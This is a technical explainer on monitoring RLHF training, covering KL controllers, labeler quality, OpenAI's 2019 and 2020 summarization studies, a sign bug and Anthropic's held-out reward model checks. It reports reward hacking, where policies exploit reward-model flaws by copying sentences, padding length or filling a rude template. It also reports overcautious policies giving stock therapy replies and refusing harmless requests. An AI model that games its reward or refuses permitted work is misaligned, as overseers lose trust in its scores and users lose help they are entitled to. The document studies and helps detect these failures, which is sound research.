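Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12. The raw error is 1, the limit cuts it to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. At a KL of 6.3, the error is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At a KL of 3, the raw error is −0.5, the limit raises it to −0.2, and β falls by 2%, which lets the policy move more freely.

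The limit stops a single noisy batch from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow. Doubling β takes at least 35 updates, and with a target of 6 the controller responds to a KL of 20 no more strongly than to one of 7.2. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) gives an example from a replication with a larger GPT-2, where KL reached 17.5 in one run despite a target of 6. The likely cause was PyTorch's version of the Adam optimizer, which made the early updates too large.

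The 2019 formula uses KL to the reference model, but the same guide mistakenly describes the controller as tracking KL to the previous policy.

Lambert's *Lecture 10*, on regularization, traces the idea to a 2017 variant of PPO that doubled or halved β to keep the KL near a target. A few projects still use a controller. *Pixelis* (2026), a recipe for reasoning about images, sets a target KL of 0.15 per token. Its controller also responds to the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, so it settles sooner and overshoots less than a purely proportional rule like the one from 2019.

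### Labels that arrive during the run

In their "online" runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept sending the current policy's outputs to labelers so that the reward model's training data kept up with the policy as it changed. They trained the reward model once before the run and retrained it 19 times during the run, each time starting from the original language model and using all the labels collected so far. Three quarters of the new labels were due by the halfway point, so most of the retraining happened early. Training paused if labels fell behind schedule.

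Retraining the reward model makes the reward curve harder to interpret, since each new version can score the same text differently. The team rescaled each version's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's outputs, which keeps the units roughly comparable. A jump in reward right after retraining can still come from the new reward model, without any change in the policy.

As a human check alongside this, labelers received questions at a constant rate, each with two responses from the starting model and two from the current policy. The share of questions on which they chose one of the policy's responses was a running win rate, with 50% meaning no improvement. OpenAI could then add the answers to the reward model's training data, because each had been used only to evaluate the policy at that moment.

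This is an easy way to add a human evaluation curve to the other two, but once labelers choose the policy 95% of the time, the win rate barely rises if the policy improves further and may not show a modest decline. The team therefore also compared finished policies with one another and with other baselines.

In the final comparisons for the style tasks, with KL held near its target, a majority of three labelers preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 88% of cases for positive text and 86% for descriptive text. They also preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on the review classifier 77% of the time, so the classifier's scores for positive reviews were a poor substitute for human judgments of how happy a story was. Online data collection made no difference on these tasks, as policies did just as well when their reward models were trained only on the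 starting model's outputs.

Collecting fresh labels during training seemed to help with summaries. Labelers preferred the online policies to those trained without fresh labels 64% of the time on Reddit posts and 65% on news. But online collection also weakened quality control. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that an answer typically came back about 30 minutes after a comparison was sent, and by the time Scale identified a careless labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model. Scale screened labelers by mixing in test questions with agreed answers, but those questions used the starting model's text, so they began to look different from the real ones as the policy changed.

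### Summarizers that copied

For the final evaluation of the summarizers, three labelers judged each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided. The "supervised model" below was trained to imitate human-written summaries.

| Comparison | Wins on TL;DR | Wins on CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF policy against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
| RLHF policy against the supervised model | 97% | 80% |
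| RLHF policy against the text's first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

Ziegler and colleagues' GPT-2 policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on CNN/Daily Mail. Yet the results, taken at face value, showed it writing far better summaries than people did, which the researchers called worrisome.

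The last row of the table shows that labelers liked the first three sentences, pasted without any training, even more than the policy's summaries. Another policy, which started from the supervised model before RLHF, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on CNN/Daily Mail. It lost to the copying policy in 80% and 74% of comparisons, respectively.

Copied sentences are usually true, which is a good reason to prefer them. The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For the supervised model, only 8 Reddit summaries and 19 news summaries were accurate. Its errors often came from swapping names or joining unrelated facts.

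But accuracy can't explain why labelers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, which the researchers found were also accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suggests that labelers wanted to work fast and had settled on the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it." Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than judging whether a summary covers the main points.

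The policy copied the first three words of a news article 78% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time when the article began with an uninformative label such as "Fully charged:". The starting model also skipped such openings, so this selectivity can't simply be attributed to the reward model.

Low agreement rates made the shortcut harder to detect. After the experiments, two of the authors labeled 100 questions that five labelers had already answered for each of two tasks. The appendix gives these rates of choosing the same response out of four:

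| Pair | Positive text | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
| Random choice | 25% | 25% |

(The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labelers, but the appendix describes the calculation in more detail and is probably right.) On TL;DR, labelers agreed with one another more than with the authors. A shortcut that only the labelers used would produce this pattern, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be chance. The test also used only responses from the starting model, which rarely copied whole sentences, so it was unlikely to expose a disagreement about copying.

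Reward and KL offered no better warning. The reward model had learned from the labelers' choices, so a copying policy earned high reward by design. Copying also uses little KL, because the starting model already does it occasionally. On news, about 8% of its sentences came straight from the source, against 97.5% for the trained policy. That change by itself requires only about 2.3 nats per sentence, or 7 for a summary of three sentences, which is less than the team's own target for positive text. (The total would be higher if the policy also changed which sentences it copied.)

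So all three readings could look healthy, and the researchers found the problem by reading the summaries and counting the copied sentences. ROUGE, an automated measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one, gave another hint, as the copying policy scored lower than the supervised model on both datasets. ROUGE is crude, but it didn't depend on the labelers.

The copying supports Ziegler and colleagues' warning against evaluating a model with the labelers who trained it. They published samples so that readers could judge for themselves. They also routinely labeled results during the project, trusting themselves to do it honestly, but they felt uneasy about publishing scores for their own models and reported only the accuracy check. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely the following year. The copied summaries were mostly true,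 but a 2024 experiment found that persuasive errors can also mislead human raters.

The copying may also depend on details of the run. When Hugging Face ran the original summarization code four years later, the reward rose, but the policy overfitted in a different way. The copying was hard to reproduce, and each attempt took almost four days. Ziegler and colleagues also saw considerable variation between runs, and on TL;DR labelers preferred their 60,000-label policy to the 30,000-label one only 40% of the time.

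### A reversed sign

During the work on positive text, a code reorganization introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the continuations that labelers would like least. The instructions told labelers never to choose sexually explicit text, however cheerful, so the reward model scored it very low. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent. The researchers found out only after training had finished.

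A reversed reward would normally produce gibberish, because gibberish also scores badly. According to OpenAI, the text stayed fluent because the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. This is puzzling at first. The intended objective is

r − β × log ratio

and reversing both signs gives

−r + β × log ratio

which pays the policy for drifting away from the reference model. The best policy would then always write something the reference model finds almost impossible. Fluent text requires

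−r − β × log ratio

so the KL term must have kept its original sign in the end.

Writer, in *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script from 2024, offers a likely explanation. One mistaken sign may have affected the code in two places, first turning the KL penalty into a bonus and then reversing the whole sum. The KL term flipped twice and was a penalty again, while the reward flipped only once. OpenAI never published the faulty code, so this is a guess, but it fits what the policy wrote. (Signs are easy to lose here. Hugging Face's guide to the same code adds the KL term to the score in a worked example where it should subtract it.)

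With that objective, the ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by exp(−r/β). Text that is very unlikely under the reference model stays unlikely, and among fluent continuations the policy favors those with the lowest scores. The KL penalty kept the output close to natural language, as intended. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but doesn't repair the reward.

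This also means KL could have looked normal all night. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but this bug left the KL penalty working. If the run used the controller, as the other positive-text runs did, it would have adjusted β as usual to keep KL near 10 nats.

The reward curves might have exposed the flipped sign, depending on where in the code the flip occurred. Weights & Biases' *Regression Report*, which charts runs of the released 2019 code, lists separate curves for the raw score, the score after the KL penalty, KL, β and entropy. If the flip came after the code recorded the raw score, that curve would have fallen steadily while the optimized total rose, and the problem would have been easy to notice. If it came earlier, both curves would have risen and the run would have looked successful.

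The human check would have been the clearest signal, if this run collected labels during training. Labelers would have preferred the starting model's ordinary text to the policy's obscene text almost every time, pushing the policy's win rate from 50% toward zero. A policy no worse than the starting model has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing 20 comparisons in a row. With labels back in half an hour, even a crude automatic alarm could have stopped the run that evening.

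Without an alarm, new labels could have made the problem worse, because the more firmly labelers rejected the explicit text, the lower the retrained reward model would have scored it and the more the reversed objective would have rewarded it.

Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeler stop a training run that had clearly gone wrong, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any assembly-line worker halt production. This is sensible because labelers may be the only people reading the outputs overnight. However, it works only for faults that labelers recognize, so they would not have stopped the training of the summarizers that copied.

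## OpenAI's 2020 summarization study: labelers judge policies at rising KL

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested how far a policy that summarizes Reddit posts can raise its reward before people stop liking its summaries. They trained several policies against one reward model, allowed some a much larger KL divergence from the reference model than others, and had labelers judge summaries from each. As the divergence grew, the summaries improved at first and then got worse, although the reward model kept scoring them highly.

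### Labelers who agreed with the researchers

The experiment's results depend on the quality of its labelers, who had been the weak point in 2019. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* describes how OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had less reason to take shortcuts. The labelers went through onboarding, asked questions in a shared chat room and had one-on-one video calls with the researchers. The researchers had spent a long time reading summaries themselves before they explained to the labelers what a good one was.

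The team stopped collecting labels during policy training. Instead, it gathered comparisons in batches, trained a reward model on them, and kept that model fixed while a policy trained. This gave the team time to catch careless labeling, since labels weren't needed in the middle of a run. A fixed reward model also keeps scores from different policies comparable.

The drawback is that fresh labels can't correct the reward model once a policy starts to exploit a flaw in it. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *on learning to summarize*, points to a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind in which training against a fixed reward model sometimes led to bizarre behavior. (One commenter on the post suggests that the 2017 experiment went wrong because it had no KL penalty.)

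Labelers in the 2020 study made the same choice as a researcher 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The difference is small enough to be chance. Comparing these rates with those from 2019 requires an adjustment, because labelers then chose among four responses instead of two, so random choices would have agreed 25% of the time instead of 50%. The table rescales each pair's agreement on Reddit summaries so that 0% is random agreement and 100% is perfect agreement.

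| Pair | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 17% | 54% |
| Two researchers | 48% | 46% |

The researchers agreed with one another about as much in both years, so the task probably hadn't become easier. The labelers' choices matched the researchers' much more closely in the later study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions and people.

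### Predicted and actual preference

All the policies started from a model trained to imitate the summaries Reddit users wrote for their own posts. The researchers varied β to control how far each policy drifted from this reference model. A drift of 250 nats improves the training objective only if it raises the reward by more than 250 times β, so if the reward can rise by at most 5, β has to be below 0.02.

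Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. The win rate measures how often labelers actually preferred the policy's summaries, and the reward model's scores for the same summaries give a predicted rate. Plotting both rates against KL shows the KL at which the two start to diverge.

Labelers found that light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, their actual preference for the summaries fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model became anti-correlated with human preferences. At that point, picking the policy with the highest reward is worse than picking one at random, because it tends to select one of the worst.

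OpenAI reports that, at the turning point, the best samples had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. Only about one human summary in a hundred scored higher, so above that level there is almost no human writing to check what a high score means. A team can calculate this percentile before training and draw it as a line on the reward curve without collecting new labels. The result comes from one reward model on one dataset, so it doesn't establish a safe limit for other runs, but crossing the line is a reason to collect human comparisons.

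### The summaries at 250 nats

The most heavily optimized policy reached a KL of 250 nats. The human-written summaries in the dataset had at most 48 tokens, and 250 nats spread over 48 tokens is about 5.2 nats per token. At that rate, the policy gave each token it wrote, on average, about 180 times the probability that the reference model gave it. By comparison, the highest KL target in the 2019 style tasks was 0.42 nats per token.

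In one post, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. OpenAI's example of an overoptimized summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends "want change this dumbass shitty ass policy pls". The man's age, the hobby and his interest in it come from the post, but the stubbornness, the harm to his academic progress and the "policy" do not. Nostalgebraist noticed that the overoptimized summaries tended to end with the same rude phrase, so the summarization model seems to have found a template that scored well and filled it with details from each post.

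A glance at the output would be enough to reject this policy, and a KL of 250 is alarming by itself. The middle of the curve is harder to judge because actual preference has started to fall while predicted preference still looks good, so human comparisons are most useful there.

Nostalgebraist also objects that the final human evaluation seems to have used the same labelers who supplied the training comparisons, which Ziegler and colleagues had warned against. This is a fair criticism of the study's headline win rates, but it matters much less for the falling part of the curve. If the judges came from the same group, the people who rejected the overoptimized summaries were the ones whose choices the reward model was supposed to predict. The curve then fell because the reward model mispredicted their choices on text unlike its training data, and not because two groups had different tastes.

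### One early reward model and many separate runs

The curve comes from an earlier version of the reward model, and a better one might have withstood more optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, increasing the data from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds only 3.3 points. These figures don't show how far a better reward model would move the peak of the curve, because they measure accuracy on existing summaries, not on summaries from a policy trained to maximize the reward model's score.

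The curve also covers only one task, short summaries of Reddit posts. Without further training, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, about as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). But that test did not involve optimizing a policy against the reward model on news, so the turning point there could be quite different.

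The curve's main limitation for monitoring is that each point is a separate policy with its own β, whereas an engineer watching one run sees successive checkpoints of a single policy. A checkpoint that passes a KL of 20 nats on its way to 250 may not behave like a policy that a higher β has held at 20.

In later experiments, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a second, fixed reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward (the score from the reward model used in training) that a policy reached at a given KL, but did not measurably improve the gold reward. If people's judgments follow the same pattern, the curve of actual preference would look similar along a single run, while the curve of predicted preference would depend on β. Two runs at the same KL could then have equally good outputs but different gaps between predicted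 and actual preference.

The study's positive results have more support. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the training pipeline from scratch with the open Pythia models and found that larger models again gained more from RLHF. Their models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### How much of the preference was length

A test of small edits revealed a bias in the reward model that its overall accuracy did not show. Labelers made minimal changes to improve summaries, and a separate group compared each original with its edited version.

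| Edits meant as improvements | Evaluators preferred the edit | 6.7B reward model scored the edit higher |
|---|---|---|
| All edits | 84.1% | 82.8% |
| Edits that shortened the summary | 76.4% | 62.6% |

A reward model can detect errors in who did what to whom and still overrate long text. The study's reward model judged edits to summaries nearly as well as people did overall, but it was almost 14 percentage points worse than people on edits that shortened a summary. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a human-written summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

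The policies' summaries grew longer until they reached the maximum length allowed. OpenAI attributes this to the labelers, who tended to prefer longer summaries, but the edit test suggests that the reward model rewarded length more than their preference warranted.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team estimated how often labelers would have preferred the policy's summaries at equal length. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, this adjustment lowered the preference for its summaries over human-written ones from 70% to 65%. A 70% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 and a 65% win rate to a gap of 0.62, so length accounted for about a quarter of the policy's lead in reward.

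Whether those five points should count depends on what the summaries are for. A longer summary can include more of the post. When labelers rated separate aspects of quality on a seven-point scale, the policies improved most on coverage. The policy's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for human-written summaries and 20% for the supervised model's. The 65% figure is more relevant to someone who needs the shortest adequate summary, while someone who mainly wants nothing important left out could reasonably use the 70% figure.

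KL is a poor substitute for measuring length directly. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested the same Reddit data and assistant dialogues using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but still has a β that controls drift. A lower β produced longer answers. But with an added penalty on length, models trained at a β of 0.05 or 0.01 wrote answers no longer than models trained at 0.5 did, and had higher KL and higher win rates. Across all settings, KL and length were only weakly correlated, so much of the drift must have come from something other than added length.

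### Optimizing ROUGE instead

Before learned reward models, researchers usually scored summaries with ROUGE, which measures word overlap. Stiennon and colleagues tested whether the learned reward was a better target than ROUGE. They used best-of-N sampling, which involves no reinforcement learning. They generated N summaries of a post, scored them all and kept the highest-scoring one. Raising N increases the optimization pressure.

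Labelers' preference for summaries picked using ROUGE, the standard metric, peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than for summaries picked using any of the reward models. Even an earlier version of the reward model, trained on about 75% as much data, was a better target than ROUGE.

Best-of-N is mild optimization. The selected summaries have a KL of at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

from the model that generated them, which is 3.6 nats for the best of 100 and 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. ROUGE therefore stopped being useful long before a policy could drift anywhere near 250 nats.

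The team also checked how often each automatic measure picked the same summary as a labeler. On pairs of summaries from the supervised models, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time. On pairs from the policy trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, which is chance level. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62% of the time on the policy's summaries.

Log probability under the supervised model did no better than ROUGE on those pairs, agreeing with labelers at most 50% of the time. The supervised model is the reference model for KL, so this log probability is also one of the two terms in KL. Among the policy's own summaries, labelers did not tend to prefer those with higher probability under the reference model.

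## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: a held-out reward model and human ratings of checkpoints

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained a general chat assistant with RLHF and checked its reward in two ways. They scored the policy's responses with a second reward model that was not used in training, and they had labelers compare checkpoints from the same run. The assistant improved a great deal, but less than its reward predicted.

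The task was much broader than summarizing. Labelers, most of them from Amazon's MTurk, held open-ended conversations with 52-billion-parameter models and saw two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In red-teaming conversations they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. About 20 people supplied about 80% of the early data. Anthropic vetted them on their writing rather than their choices, and later found that its researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, well below the rate in OpenAI's summarization study.

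### Splitting the comparisons in half

The first check works like the split between training and test data in ordinary machine learning. The team divided about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. It then trained the policy against one reward model and used the other, the held-out reward model, only for scoring. Both scores should rise if the policy learns something that people generally like, but only the first model's score should rise if the policy exploits a quirk of that model.

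Bai and colleagues gave the two reward models' scores a common zero point by subtracting from each model's scores its average on a fixed set of several thousand samples.

Anthropic ran the experiment with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one version, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes then scored all seven policies, which gave 49 pairings in each version.

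In every case the training and held-out scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out score was lower. In the run that the paper plots, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples. That number would presumably change with the learning rate, the amount of comparison data and the length of the responses (at most 32 tokens in these experiments).

The policy can improve even as a gap opens between the two scores. If the training score has risen by 3 and the held-out score by 2.4, the policy may well have improved, but by less than the reward curve indicates. It is much more worrying if the held-out score falls while the training score rises.

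Bai and colleagues also conclude that larger reward models are more robust. They found that larger held-out models separated good policies from bad ones more sharply, but a reward model can discriminate well on ordinary text and still have flaws that a policy can exploit. Their more direct evidence is that policies trained against small reward models eventually did poorly when scored by a 52-billion-parameter model, while policies of the same sizes trained against a 52-billion-parameter model did better. However, the scoring model had the same size and pretraining as the larger training model, so it may have shared some of that model's errors and scored the policies that exploited them too highly.

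### Why two reward models can share errors

Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because splitting the data at random removes only the errors that come from the particular comparisons in one half.

Both halves of the preference data reflect the same labelers' habits. Anthropic told labelers that "lying isn't helpful", but they often preferred replies with web addresses that didn't work. Two reward models trained on such choices can both learn to overrate invented links, and a policy that invents them would then score higher on both.

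The models also share their pretraining, and Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters in *Helping or Herding?*. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, then trained five reward models from each copy for each task. On ordinary test comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But when one of them selected the best of several responses, reward models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much more highly than those from other runs did. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore think that Anthropic's check, in which both reward models had the same pretraining data, may have understated reward hacking.

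Developers can also build the held-out reward model on a different base model from the training reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, describe two reward models that one developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". A held-out reward model built on a different base is less likely to share the training reward model's biases, although it will have its own.

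Adding more reward models helps only with errors that they don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training against an average of many reward models approaches the result of training on the ideal reward if their errors cancel out. Eisenstein and colleagues saw shared errors persist in practice. Even with five separately pretrained reward models, assistants came to overuse formulaic answers. So a gap between the training and held-out scores is good evidence of overoptimization, but agreement is only weak evidence against it.

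### Elo ratings of checkpoints

For the second check, labelers chatted with two models at once. Both models replied at every turn, the labeler picked one reply, and the conversation went on. Each pick counted as a win for the model that wrote the reply, unless the labeler was unsure, in which case the team discarded it. The team also removed unsure choices from the reward model's training data, so the prediction and the measurement concern the same kind of choice.

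Bai and colleagues turned the wins into Elo ratings by finding the ratings that make the recorded choices most probable. This is the same fit that produces a reward model, except that each checkpoint gets one number instead of each response. One unit of reward is again worth about 174 Elo points, and an Elo gap converts to a win rate by

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Elo gap / 400))

The factor 174 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. If the reward has risen by 2 since the start of training, the predicted lead is 348 Elo points and the predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.87)), or 88%. (The paper prints the win-rate formula without the minus sign, which gives the weaker model's share of wins.) If labelers prefer the new checkpoint only 70% of the time, its measured lead is 147 points, 201 fewer than predicted.

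Labelers' ratings of Anthropic's checkpoints rose substantially during training, but the reward significantly overestimated them. To find out why, the team computed the Elo ratings in four ways:

| Source of the rating | Conversation before the reply | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on held-out prompts | Written earlier, with other models | Reward model's scores |
| Reward on the labelers' chats | Written with the models under test | Reward model's scores |
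| Reward model's choices in those chats | Written with the models under test | Reward model, picking a winner each time |
| Labelers' choices | Written with the models under test | Labelers |

The step from the first row to the second accounted for a significant part of the shortfall. Bai and colleagues attribute it to distribution shift, here a change in the conversations. On held-out prompts, the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had started. In conversations with labelers, the models under test had written all the earlier replies too, and the reward model scored the results lower. This part of the shortfall comes from logging reward on a different kind of conversation than the one people rated, so it doesn't show that the reward model misjudged anything.

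Replacing the reward model's scores with its choices made little difference, so the size of its scores wasn't the main problem. The remaining difference between the third and fourth rows is disagreement over the same pairs of replies, which is the part that matters for overoptimization.

Another possible cause, according to the paper, is that Elo ratings assume gaps add up. If checkpoint C beats B by 2 units of reward and B beats A by 2, C should beat A by 4, which means winning 98% of the time. In practice, C's lead over A may be smaller, even if the other two comparisons were accurate.

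A team using this check should therefore run the reward model on the exact replies its labelers compared. Otherwise a difference in prompts can look like a failure of the reward model. Elo ratings also can't correct for what the labelers overlook. Labelers preferred the final assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, but Anthropic didn't expect them to check many facts, and Bai and colleagues advise caution about the result.

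### Reward against the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues plotted reward against the square root of KL and found that the curves were close to straight lines for much of the run. On such a line, doubling the reward gain takes four times the KL.

Their explanation starts from a small change to the policy. At the start, KL is 0, which is the lowest it can be, so a small step in any direction raises it only in proportion to the square of the step. Reward is different because nobody has optimized the starting model for it. The starting model isn't at a peak, so a small step can raise the reward in direct proportion to its size. In symbols, suppose a step of size ε changes the policy to

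π(y) = π_ref(y) × (1 + ε h(y))

where h says which responses become more likely and averages to zero under the reference model. Then, for small ε,

KL ≈ ½ ε² × variance of h

reward gain = ε × covariance of r and h

Eliminating ε gives

reward gain ≈ ρ σ √(2 KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward on the reference model's outputs and ρ is the correlation between r and h. The slope of the line thus depends on how widely the rewards vary and how well the policy's changes follow them.

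For example, a reference model might choose equally often between answer A, which scores 1, and answer B, which scores 0. Training it to choose A 60% of the time raises the mean reward by 0.1 and gives a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the reference. Training it to choose A 70% of the time instead raises the mean reward by 0.2 and gives a KL divergence of 0.082 nats, about four times as much.

Bai and colleagues infer that most of RLHF training stays in this region of small changes. A run's KL can still reach tens of nats, because a response has many tokens and small changes to each of them can add up.

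They also guessed that the line might be an upper limit on the reward at a given KL. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the σ√(2 KL) limit for bell-curve rewards also holds for any reward whose extremes are no more common than in a bell curve. Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since found an exact expression for the policy that best trades reward against the penalty:

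reward gain = β × [ KL from π to π_ref + KL from π_ref to π ]

In the example with two answers, a 90/10 split is optimal when β is 0.455. The two KLs are 0.37 and 0.51 nats, and multiplying their sum by 0.455 gives the reward gain of 0.40. When rewards follow a bell curve exactly, the two KLs are equal and the limit is again the square-root line. A team can estimate this limit before training, using only samples from the starting model and their scores. In tests on safety and summarization, policies trained with PPO and GRPO stayed well below it.

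Bai and colleagues hoped that making training more predictable would help reveal unexpected behavior, though they didn't build or test an alarm. An alarm could check whether the reward keeps rising in line with the square root of the KL. Suppose the reward has risen by 1 at a KL of 4 and by 2 at a KL of 16. It should then have risen by 3 at a KL of 36. If the rise is only 2.2, the policy is moving further from its starting point with little gain in reward. If the rise is 5, the policy may have found a rare kind of response with an extreme score, as in the heavy-tailed examples, and someone should read the highest-scoring outputs.

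A straight line doesn't prove quality, because the policy could produce one while exploiting a flaw in the reward. Plotting the held-out score on the same axes is more informative. If only the held-out line bends, that suggests the two reward models' scores have begun to diverge.

The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when the same reward model was used to train and score them. If this holds generally, a team could use the slope from a small model's run, which takes less compute, to forecast a large model's run.

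The KL penalty had almost no influence on these runs. Anthropic set β to 0.001, and KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1 (about 17 Elo points). Bai and colleagues suspect that they could have dropped it. The KL curve therefore mostly shows how far training moved the policy from its starting point with little restraint from the penalty.

### Stock replies to sensitive questions

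Earlier in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For instance, they recommended therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. The total reward was a poor measure of this problem because it combined rewards from two kinds of prompts.

Bai and colleagues separated the scores for helpfulness prompts from those for red-teaming prompts and compared each set with the range of scores in the human comparison data. The policy's helpfulness scores lay well within the range, but its harmlessness scores lay in the far upper tail, where the reward model had few training examples. They concluded that training had over-optimized harmlessness and under-optimized helpfulness. Like the 99th-percentile line in OpenAI's summarization study, this comparison needs no new labels.

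The way Anthropic collected the data made this failure likely. A policy can score well on harmful requests by refusing, which is much easier to learn than giving good help. Because labelers in red-teaming conversations picked the more harmful reply, the conversations kept getting worse. The data had many examples of what to avoid but few of excellent replies, such as explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it.

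The team partly fixed the stock replies by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. It also planned to collect new harmlessness data by having labelers pick the best reply.

Researchers who still train on the public version of this data can have the same problem. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park trained policies that users can steer toward helpfulness or harmlessness. When harmlessness had most of the weight, the policies refused even to list the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training, which was trained on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, scored these refusals positively, while a held-out reward model from another developer scored them negatively. A held-out model trained on the other half of Anthropic's comparisons might well have scored the refusals positively too.

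### Weekly retraining on fresh comparisons

The stock replies were one symptom of a wider problem. A reward model has little data on the high-scoring responses that training produces. Bai and colleagues' main remedy was "iterated online RLHF". They trained the best policy they could, had labelers compare its replies, and added the new comparisons to the old ones. They then trained a new reward model on the combined data and a new policy against that reward model. They repeated this roughly weekly for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 comparisons. The reward model stayed fixed during each run, unlike in OpenAI's 2019 experiments.

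The team gave labelers several checkpoints at once because RLHF makes a policy's replies less varied, and the newest policy alone would have supplied a narrow set of comparisons. This also showed which checkpoints the labelers preferred.

The final reward model predicted the labelers' choice 74% of the time on data from the starting model and 67% of the time on the new data from the RLHF policies. Some of this drop is to be expected, since two good replies are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

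To test whether fresh data helped, Bai and colleagues trained two policies for helpfulness with the same settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. They trained one reward model only on comparisons of the starting model's replies. The other's comparisons came in equal parts from the starting model, from picking the best of several replies with an early reward model, and from the weekly policies. Labelers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

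The experiment shows that comparisons of better replies are worth more than the same number of comparisons of weaker ones. It doesn't isolate the weekly loop, because another third of the mixture also came from improved replies. The labelers probably got better over the course of the project as well, as the paper acknowledges, so the later data may have been cleaner. The weekly data also contained no red-teaming conversations and so couldn't supply the missing examples of excellent replies to harmful requests. (In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that the benefit of retraining levels off after about three rounds.)

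### Similar checks at Meta

Meta used both kinds of check on the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It collected over a million preference comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. It compared candidate models within each version mainly by its own reward models' scores, and saved human evaluation for the major versions.

Meta's held-out check used a more general reward model, trained on a variety of open datasets. Meta reported that it had not yet seen the two models' scores diverge and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. Its second reward model was probably more independent than Anthropic's, because it learned largely from other people's choices. But the main helpfulness reward model was also trained partly on open datasets, so the two probably shared some data. Meta gives no curves for this comparison, so it is hard to know how large a divergence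 the team could have detected.

Three annotators also rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched those ratings well overall. Meta's reward models rated the later versions above ChatGPT. The lead shrank when GPT-4 was the judge, though the latest version still won more than 60% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the largest Llama 2 model to ChatGPT in 36% of cases and called 31.5% ties, so it won about 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Meta warned that its reward models might favor its own policy.

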